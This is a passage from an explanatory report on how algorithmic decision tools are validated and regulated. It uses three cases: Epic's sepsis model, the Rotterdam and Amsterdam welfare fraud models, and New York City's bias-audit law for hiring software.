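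The disagreement over definitions matters more for the AUC. Singh said in the university's statement that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Wong and colleagues add that the original model used antibiotics as an input. If a doctor prescribes an antibiotic at 2:00 and the score jumps at 2:15, the alert may well be correct, but the doctor already suspected an infection. The Michigan team excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened.

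Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis. Epic had measured how well the model predicted sepsis that doctors recognized and hospitals billed for, while Michigan measured something closer to what a hospital wants from a warning. A buyer who saw only "0.76 to 0.83" could not have known which of the two Epic had measured.

Michigan Medicine is also only one academic hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in external tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, which matches the best of Epic's own figures. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested it in two county emergency departments in Houston, and Wong and colleagues list that study among several that found poor performance. Neither Michigan's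 0.63 nor Epic's figure should therefore be taken as the model's true accuracy, and the spread of results is more useful than either.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of the model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The new version consists of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis, which requires a suspected infection and a measurable decline in organ function. Each hospital can adjust the model to its own past patients. These changes address several criticisms of the first version, though none of the sources establishes that the Michigan study led Epic to make them.

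Wong and colleagues published the first large external test of this version in February 2026. It covered 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. All four systems had already adjusted the model to their local patients. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers set each one's cutoff at the score that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Cutoff needed | Alerts that were right |
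|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites of its own, so this time the outside results roughly agree with the developer's. Wong and colleagues cite only a video call with two Epic employees as the source for Epic's figures. The old model ran silently at all four systems, with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new model beat it on every measure at all four.

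Most alerts were still false. The figures in the table are also generous, because they count an alert as correct if sepsis followed at any later point in the visit. Wong and colleagues also checked whether sepsis began within 12 hours of an individual high score. By that measure, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the total but would not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

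The test also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before a blood count was available, because the model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without one. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If those cases counted as misses, Michigan's 60% sensitivity would fall to about 42%. Counting them that way is probably too harsh, since a warning has little time to help someone who arrives already ill with sepsis. But a hospital with a slow laboratory should expect less from the model than its AUC suggests.

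Other weaknesses would tend to make the model look more accurate than it is. The definition of sepsis requires that a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, so untreated cases are not counted. An alert may also prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The researchers checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new model went into use. They did not study whether the model reduced deaths, which is its purpose.

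### A federal rule on disclosure, and its repeal

The 2021 study led to calls for more openness. Habib, Lin and Grant argued in an accompanying editorial, *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (2021), that hospitals should employ data scientists to test such models. They also expected local testing to become very difficult as models grew more complex, which would give developers a greater duty to publish how they had built and tested their products. The 2026 study suggests they were too pessimistic about testing, because researchers can compare a model's scores with patients' outcomes however complex the model is.

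The US government introduced a disclosure rule in December 2023. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), in the health department, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. Under ONC's (2023) timeline, a new criterion for decision support applied to certified products from January 1, 2025.

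The criterion covered any predictive tool that a developer supplied with certified software, provided the tool had derived its rules from training or example data. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that the definition took no account of how risky a tool was, so the rule applied to a model that predicts missed appointments as well as one that predicts sepsis. Developers had to give users 31 facts, which ONC called source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a health-care blog, lists the main ones:

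- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it is for
- its known risks and limits
- the data behind it
- how the developer validated it, and the results
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

Developers also had to manage the risks of their tools and keep the information up to date. This information was much like a model card, except that developers had to provide it to users of the software rather than to the public.

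This requirement will last just under two years. ONC finalized a deregulatory rule called HTI-5 on October 26, 2026, and the change takes effect on December 28. The proposed rule would have removed 34 of the program's 60 criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final version removes only 14 and revises seven, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). But it still drops the source attribute and risk management requirements for predictive tools, along with the duty to keep both current, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

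According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC also considers algorithm safety a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, and for a federal rule against discrimination. It expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion.

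A large majority of public comments opposed removing the disclosures. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were always the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, not bedside clinicians. Their argument seems better, since crash-test reports are useful even though few drivers read them. The appeal to the FDA is also weak, because many of the tools in health records fall outside its device review.

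Hospitals can still demand the same 31 facts in their purchase contracts. A large university system will probably get them. A rural hospital with one records vendor and no data scientist has less bargaining power and is less able to test the tool on its own.

### What a local test adds

If the disclosure rule had existed in 2018, it might have helped a careful buyer of the sepsis model. In a frank model card, Epic would have stated that it identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it to the doctor's first action, and an expert could have guessed from this that the AUC was too high. Epic could not have included the figure of 0.63, because nobody knew it until someone compared the model's scores with what happened to Michigan's patients.

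Hospitals need some local information to judge the model, such as how common sepsis is among their own patients. In Oregon, 6.4% of the visits tested involved sepsis, and the model caught 60% of cases while wrongly flagging about 12% of other patients. Out of 10,000 visits, that makes 384 correct alerts and 1,123 false ones, so about 25% of alerts are correct. At a hospital like MetroHealth, where only 1.8% of visits involve sepsis, the same model with the same two rates would produce 108 correct alerts and 1,178 false ones. Only 8% of alerts would be correct, even though the software and the developer's documentation would be the same.

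In practice, the two rates also vary between hospitals. MetroHealth did much better than this calculation implies, because the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of its patients without sepsis. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have when they arrive than those that develop during a long, complicated stay. The right cutoff varies too. A cutoff of 37 catches 60% of cases at Emory, but Michigan needed a cutoff of 14 to catch the same share. If Michigan had used Emory's cutoff, it would have missed many more patients, with no sign of a fault.

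Local testing also has limits. A hospital with 5,000 visits a year and a sepsis rate of 2% has about 100 cases a year to test on. If the model catches 60 of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly ten percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish a mediocre tool from a fairly good one. Small hospitals would have to pool their results or wait several years. Local data also would not show who paid for a model or what its developer left out of the training set, so hospitals depend on the developer's record for that information.

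Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without validating them internally. Bank supervisors expected banks to validate their models, but hospitals don't have to switch off a tool because of a journal article. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version of its sepsis model. More than 100 organizations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study.

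## Welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam and Amsterdam both used machine learning to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. A false alert takes up some staff time for the city, while the recipient may have to hand over bank statements or let investigators search the laundry. Their interests are therefore further apart than those of a hospital and its patients, who both want a sepsis warning to be right. Rotterdam ran its model for about four years and kept poor records of the choices behind it. Amsterdam followed nearly all the standard advice and stopped after one pilot.

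The background to both cities' work was a national scandal over childcare benefits. The government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, partly by using an algorithm, and resigned over it in 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants.

### Rotterdam's model

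From 2017, Rotterdam used a model developed with the consultancy Accenture to decide which of its about 30,000 welfare recipients to re-examine. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe the model in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. Like Epic's second sepsis model, it consisted of small decision trees, 500 in all. It used 315 facts about a person, including age, gender, neighborhood, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance, to calculate a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by score, treated the top tenth as high risk and investigated roughly 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. Some had to send in documents, and others had investigators in their homes counting toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to a large repayment demand or to benefits being cut or stopped.

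The model learned from about 12,700 welfare recipients whom the city had already investigated, each labeled "fraud" or "no fraud". The city had picked some at random and others because of anonymous tips, because they belonged to a group under special study (all young men in one neighborhood, for instance), or because an earlier version of the model had ranked them highly. About half of the 12,700 had broken some rule, compared with 21% in a random sample. Only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have included about 880. Age was by far the most important input, yet the model had very few examples on which to base its scores for young people.

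Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. If the figure refers to the share of investigations that found something, the model would have raised that share from 21% to about 32%, and about two out of three people it selected would still have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the accuracy curve for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". Her description is a little harsh if the 50% figure is right, but that improvement is still weak for a system that sends investigators into people's homes.

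### The audit office's warning

The first serious outside criticism came from the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, in April 2021. Its report, *gekleurde technologie* ("colored technology"), found that nobody could trace how the city had settled the ethical questions the model raised. The city had no complete list of its algorithms, had put no one in overall charge of them, and did not evaluate whether they worked better than older methods. The auditors also warned that one input, low literacy, could act as a proxy, or stand-in, for a trait such as ethnic origin. The city accepted all six of their recommendations. In answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the national government relayed Rotterdam's assurance that it examined its inputs critically for discrimination. The city needed to keep better records of those checks.

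FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union and a civil rights group, asked the city council to halt the profiling until it was clear whether it could be lawful. They wanted the city to help recipients with their paperwork instead. Rotterdam put the model on hold in mid-2021. (The Pulitzer Center's article credits a later journalistic investigation with forcing the suspension, but that investigation appeared in 2023.)

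The city told the journalists that its own assessments had found bias, which remained after it changed the inputs four times. It also confirmed that it had never used a script in its code for checking whether the model selected some groups too often. Both statements can be true if the staff used other tests, but an outsider would need the records of those tests to confirm this.

### What the journalists found

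Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, asked governments across Europe for the code, data and documents behind their welfare fraud models. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of agencies to hand over its trained model, after nearly two years of negotiation. It refused to release the training data on privacy grounds, but accidentally included them in the source code of some charts. The journalists therefore had better access than most paid auditors get.

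They ran two kinds of test. One compared scores between real groups in the data, such as men and women. For the other, they made two copies of the whole dataset, set everyone's gender to "man" in one and "woman" in the other, and scored both. Only gender differed between the copies, so any gap in scores came from the model's treatment of gender.

| Comparison | How much more often the model flagged the first group |
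|---|---|
| Poor Dutch, against good Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Language requirement not passed, against passed about two years ago | over 1.5 times |
| Women, against men | 1.25 times |
| Migrant mother, against single Dutch man | over 5 times |

Braun and colleagues also built a profile they called Sara, a single mother with money problems. They gave everyone in the data her traits in different combinations and averaged the scores:

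- Changing only the gender from man to woman raised the average score by 0.022 for people without children and by 0.018 for parents.
- Changing only whether she was single made little difference, but the length of her current or last relationship mattered. The highest-scoring combination was a mother with a two-year relationship and 500 days of financial trouble.
- The model flagged mothers with financial difficulties almost three times as often as men with the opposite traits.
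- When the journalists also set her age to 28, more than 28% of the copies passed a threshold that only 10% of the original people had passed.

In a separate test, changing only age raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.559. Because the city selected people by rank, even a rise of 0.02 can move someone near the cutoff past hundreds of others.

The journalists did not have the fraud labels, so they could not check whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often. If those groups did, some of the gaps in scores would reflect real differences. But recorded fraud is a poor guide because it depends on whom the city had chosen to investigate. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and agreed that its language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

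### Why a recipient could not contest the score

Rotterdam selected welfare recipients for interviews through random samples, themed studies or the model. The audit office found that recipients could not get a clear view of the algorithm's part in their invitation, and they could not dispute a score they did not know about. In the United States, by contrast, a borrower who is refused a loan is entitled to reasons.

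Even if a recipient had somehow learned that her score was 0.61, she would not have known the reasons for it, because the score was a sum of 500 decision trees and came with no explanation. Some of the inputs were caseworkers' opinions of her, which she could hardly disprove. Another was a code for her language. The city admitted that it did not know what the value 0 meant in that code, although people with that value were over-represented among the high scores.

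Factual errors would have been easier to challenge. Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group, gives the example of an algorithm that still counts savings an applicant no longer has. A recipient who saw the record could correct that error. But correct data could harm her just as much. A 26-year-old whose age is recorded correctly can only argue that the city should not hold it against her, and to do that she needs to know that it did.

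She could have challenged a later cut to her benefits, but that dispute would have been about what the investigators found in her home, not why they had come.

*Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) gives the advice of an independent commission on the Rotterdam case. The foundation Algorithm Audit convened the commission without an assignment from the city. Its members pointed out that Dutch administrative law and European data protection law already require municipalities to explain their decisions, and judged Rotterdam's method too complex to meet that standard. They would allow profiling under strict conditions, alongside random samples and selection by experts. They also assessed each input, accepting missed appointments and age but rejecting gender, neighborhood, low literacy, number of children, visits to a psychologist and "assertiveness".

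### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. Smart Check scored new welfare applications, while Rotterdam's model had scored people already receiving welfare. Amsterdam's caseworkers check every application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who find no wrongdoing more than half the time. Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy, says the city may have "wrongly harassed people" in those cases.

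Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* lists Amsterdam's goals for the model, taken from the city's internal documents: investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform the caseworkers. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Recipients have to repay any overpayment, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing such debts as the real aim, ahead of catching fraudsters.

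Amsterdam's developers chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that largely adds up a separate contribution from each input. It used only 15 inputs, such as previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. In principle, staff could have told an applicant that the number of addresses on file had raised her score above the threshold, which nobody in Rotterdam could have done.

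The model still learned from 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% in practice. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned that a model trained on past cases inherits past biases.

Amsterdam assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. None of them was a disinterested third party, since the first two belonged to the city and Deloitte had a €35,000 contract with it. Hans de Zwart, a former head of Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, was more independent and far more critical. He saw "fundamental [and] unfixable problems" in using the model on real people.

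The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of welfare recipients, advocates and others, also objected. The city first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and the council's comments led the developers to cut the number of inputs and drop age. In March 2022, however, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that the method was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the city would score about 970 honest people in every 1,000 applicants to find 30 others. The city went ahead. Open Research Amsterdam, a platform that presents the city's projects, credits the council with "valuable input on the design and use" of the algorithm, although the council had advised the city to abandon it.

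### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city tested its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. For applicants with and without Dutch nationality, the results were as follows:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
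| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more often wrong. Amsterdam chose the second measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups.

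Even if the city had succeeded completely on the measure it chose, non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would still have run a greater risk of being flagged than Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate. The table implies that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would have flagged 15/53, or 28%, of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 15/40, or about 37%, of the non-Dutch. When groups differ in this way, only a model that never wrongly flags anyone can be equal on all four measures, so somebody has to choose among them.

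### Reweighting and the live pilot

To reduce the bias, the developers reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. They did the opposite among cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link the model had learned between a non-Western background and a problem application. Reweighting closed most of the gap the city had targeted, but the gap between parents and others widened. De Zwart warned that the model might still treat smaller groups, such as migrant women, unfairly and that these biases would be hard to detect.

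Amsterdam also did something rare and measured the bias of its caseworkers. The following table shows which group had the higher share of wrongly flagged applicants at each stage:

| Stage | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| After reweighting | About equal | Men |
| Live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

In Amsterdam's internal tests, the reweighted model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. In the 2023 pilot, it scored nearly 1,600 real applications and flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although the aim was to flag fewer. It was also hardly better than they were at finding applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cutoff of 0.56 was too low, which the city could easily have fixed. The bias was harder to fix because it had reversed direction and nobody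 could explain why.

Chance may explain part of the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, which is 22% more. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the numbers were 160 men and 195 women, also a 22% difference, the chance would be only about one in thirty. The pilot was large enough to show that the model had not met its goals, but it may have been too small to establish which groups the model disadvantaged.

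The comparison with caseworkers also has a weakness. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. But according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two methods on the same applicants.

The project team could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate, according to the team's manager, Paul de Koning. The team wanted about another year to improve the model, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The city puts the cost at roughly €500,000, plus Deloitte's fee.

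Amsterdam was unusually open with the journalists, who could not legally see applicants' records. They sent their tests to the city, which ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's results. The process also exposed a gap in the city's records, because officials who reran parts of their earlier analysis could not fully reproduce it.

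### Did the principles work in Amsterdam?

There is a good case that evaluation helped Amsterdam end its pilot within months. The city had set two tests, whether the model was fair and whether it was better than the caseworkers, and it had the figures to see that the model failed both. Rotterdam had no comparable evidence on record and used its model to select people for investigation for about four years.

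The figures did not determine the decision, since De Koning's team had the same results and wanted to continue. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticized him. The documentation helped because a politician who had to answer for the project could read it.

The Participation Council had asked the city to stop 20 months earlier. Anke van der Vliet, one of its members, said possible discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" for its opposition, so the pilot supported part of its case. But the council mainly objected to the experiment itself, and would have done so even if the pilot had gone perfectly. De Zwart agrees. He grants that the city used every tool the responsible-AI field recommends, but says it used them on "fundamentally a bad idea". Amnesty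 International (2023) argues that building such systems without bias or discrimination is practically impossible.

City staff reply by pointing to the caseworkers who already screen every applicant. The city's own analysis found that these caseworkers wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping the model was also a decision to return to caseworker screening. Amsterdam has promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. Van der Vliet says her group always considered the existing system discriminatory.

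The reply would be stronger if Smart Check had spared hundreds of honest applicants an investigation. That would have been a real answer to the council's argument about proportionality, but the pilot provided no such benefit to weigh against the intrusion. Testing can inform a dispute about purpose in this way, but no result from a bias test or impact assessment can settle whether a city may treat people as suspects because they resemble others who made mistakes.

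That question was for the elected city council to decide, but the council learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was originally due to start and about four years after the city began working on Smart Check. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. An early vote might have gone either way, but the people considering the objection would have had the authority to act on it.

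The models could also have served a different purpose. El Aazani and colleagues would allow more kinds of profiling if the city used re-examinations to help people correct their claims, in practice and not just in its letters. De Zwart asks why the city does not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. That model might use much of the same data, and a false alert would lead to an unnecessary offer of help.

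Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* presents an unresolved dispute over whether responsible AI can ever deliver on its promises or whether some uses are incompatible with human rights. Bodaar says that it may not yet be time to use AI to evaluate welfare applicants, and that the city won't do so again.

### Registers and rules for public algorithms

Amsterdam described Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register, a public website that listed 1,424 government algorithms in spring 2026. The entry, titled *Researchworthiness* in the site's automatic English translation, covers the goals, the data and the human checks. The city last changed it in September 2025 and marks the model as out of use. The entry still says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and selects applications better than staff do. It leaves out the pilot's results, so a resident who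 relied on the register would conclude that the city had dropped a successful tool.

As of late 2025, Dutch law did not require public bodies to publish their algorithms, according to *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, a draft bill by members of parliament Six Dijkstra and Kathmann. Parliament had passed motions, which put pressure on ministers but are not law. According to Computable, one motion told the national government to register every new high-risk algorithm and assess its effect on human rights. Another, from 2023, asked all public bodies to tell citizens within two years which algorithms and personal data they use to make decisions.

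The register has one category for high-risk AI as the European Union's AI Act defines it, and another for "impactful" algorithms that directly affect people or businesses. Of 273 impactful algorithms at 14 ministries, only 13 count as high-risk under the AI Act, which excludes systems whose rules people wrote entirely by hand. Amsterdam once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighborhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. The act would not cover a similar scorecard today if officials wrote all its rules themselves, even if the scorecard was unfair.

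General law still applies to all of these systems, including the bans on discrimination and the duty to explain decisions. The Dutch data protection authority has coordinated the supervision of algorithms since 2023, but an outside evaluation found it reluctant to explain how the rules apply to specific cases. Cities also add their own rules. Rotterdam adopted a governance policy for algorithms in 2022, and Gemeente Rotterdam (2025) proposed a revision that incorporates lessons from the audit office. Gemeente.nu reports that a second audit of the city was much less critical than the first.

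Six Dijkstra and Kathmann want to require public bodies to test for discrimination before they use any algorithm that builds risk profiles, including one with handwritten rules. Public bodies would also have to publish the results and the traits they tested for in the register, and mention the profiling in their letters to the people concerned. Under these rules, welfare recipients in Rotterdam would at least have known that they had a risk score they could contest.

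In a letter published by the Dutch upper house, the Eerste Kamer (2026), a member of the government describes a plan to request research on how parliament can check the government's use of algorithms. The member would make the request jointly with the state secretary for the interior, through the research center WODC. In December 2025, the state secretary had told the upper house that the work could not yet start because suitable researchers lacked the capacity.

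## New York City's audit law for hiring tools

The Dutch bill would make public bodies test their risk profiles for discrimination and publish the results. New York City has placed a similar duty on employers since July 2023 under Local Law 144, which it enacted in late 2021. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, in this case software for hiring and promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

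### What the law requires

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), defines these as tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to make predictions about candidates or classify them, and that substantially assist or replace human judgment. The law covers early screening as well as the final choice. It doesn't cover software that searches a database for promising people, because those people have not applied for a job.

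An employer may use such a tool for a job at a New York office only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must post a summary that gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. Ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualities it assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough. Applicants have no right to a human review unless another law provides one.

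Auditors count as independent if they do not work for the employer or the vendor, took no part in developing or using the tool, and have no material financial interest in either company. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) does not approve auditors. The employer or the vendor chooses one and pays the fee.

The law places the duty to have an audit on employers because the city has no power over vendors based elsewhere. But most employers lease their tools, and usually neither they nor their auditors can inspect the vendor's training data or the model's inner workings. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also leave the auditor to decide what access to seek, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

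A violation costs $500 to $1,500 a day, but the law's text is unclear about whether each tool, applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation. An audit that finds large disparities has no consequences under Local Law 144. The employer must still obey ordinary discrimination law, but a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces it.

### The impact ratio

The main result of an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Auditors calculate it for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two.

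Suppose 500 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 150 of the men (30%) and 78 of the women (26%). The impact ratio for women is 26/30, or 0.87. If the tool had advanced 60 women (20%), the ratio would be 0.67.

Under the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in US employment law, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool unless someone brings a discrimination case.

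When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of 116 of these audits by researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, criticizes this method because employers set their own cutoffs. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of their rates is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 16 of them are men, women advance at a quarter of the men's rate.

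### What the ratio cannot reveal

An impact ratio does not measure whether a tool picks good workers. A program that chose applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group, but it would be useless to the employer. Checking whether a tool predicts performance would require comparing its scores with how people did in the job, and even that comparison would leave out everyone the employer turned down.

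The required categories are also narrow, covering sex and race but not disability, age or pregnancy. A hypothetical video-interview tool that marks applicants down for pauses could reject everyone with a stammer while hardly changing the ratios for sex and race. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes the narrow list partly to industry lobbying.

Another weakness comes from pooling. An audit may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. The following invented figures show what can happen:

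| Job | Men advanced | Women advanced | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 60 of 200 (30%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.50 (women) |
| Cashier | 50 of 100 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 110 of 300 (37%) | 115 of 300 (38%) | 0.96 (men) |

A woman who applies to be an engineer is half as likely as a man to be selected, but the audit that pools both jobs shows women slightly ahead because more of them applied for the job that was easier to get. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study of how real hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

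Many applicants also decline to state their sex or race, and 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected had such gaps. In the first example, suppose another 200 applicants gave no sex and all were women. If the tool rejected all of them, the women's selection rate would be 78/500, or 15.6%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.87 to 0.52. If it advanced all of them, the women's selection rate would be nearly twice the men's. Gerchick and colleagues calculated these lower and upper limits for the real audits and found that the lower limit was below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. They concede that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed the same mix as among the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

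### The search for audits at 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find the audits and notices. They started from a list of employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates, added some large internship providers and companies already known to have published audits, and drew a random sample of 391. They trained 155 students to search each employer's website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed for up to 30 minutes. The researchers checked everything the students found, and Consumer Reports, a consumer group, emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

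| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The students often clicked through 17 or more pages without success, and some apparent notices were statements that the company did not use such tools. The count of notices is probably too low, because the students did not submit applications and so could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample also leans toward professional jobs, so it provides little evidence about jobs in warehouses or shops.

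### Null compliance

The lack of audits from about 95% of these employers doesn't show that they broke the law. An employer that uses no such tool has nothing to audit, and an employer that does use one decides for itself whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues use the term **null compliance** for this result, in which an observer can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate a violation rate because they don't know how many employers are required to have an audit.

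The uncertainty comes from the words "substantially assist". Under DCWP's rules, a tool does this if its output is the only factor in a decision, if the employer gives it more weight than any other factor, or if the employer uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if a company gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25%. If the company raises the interview to 40% and cuts references to 20%, the score keeps its 40% but no longer outweighs every other factor, so the company needs no audit, provided it doesn't let the score overrule other conclusions. An applicant can't see these weights, and one company might audit its software and notify the applicant while another with identical software does neither.

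Of the 26 employers that answered Consumer Reports' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and all 23 may have been right. One company had published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its kind of tool.

Employers also have a financial reason to read the definition narrowly. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day) and note that a discrimination case can cost far more. A published ratio below 0.8 can serve as evidence in such a case. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with two ratios below 0.8, though they could not establish why.

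This may help explain why only nine of the 386 ratios in their collection were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, using a larger and later collection, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The figures differ partly because the second counts audits rather than ratios, and an audit with dozens of ratios is counted if just one is below 0.8. Both collections include only audits that somebody was willing to publish.

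### The quality of the published audits

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. The 116 audits they collected came from 44 reports by 11 auditors. Employers often replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address, so the researchers had to save copies to compare them. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires an audit every year that the tool stays in use.

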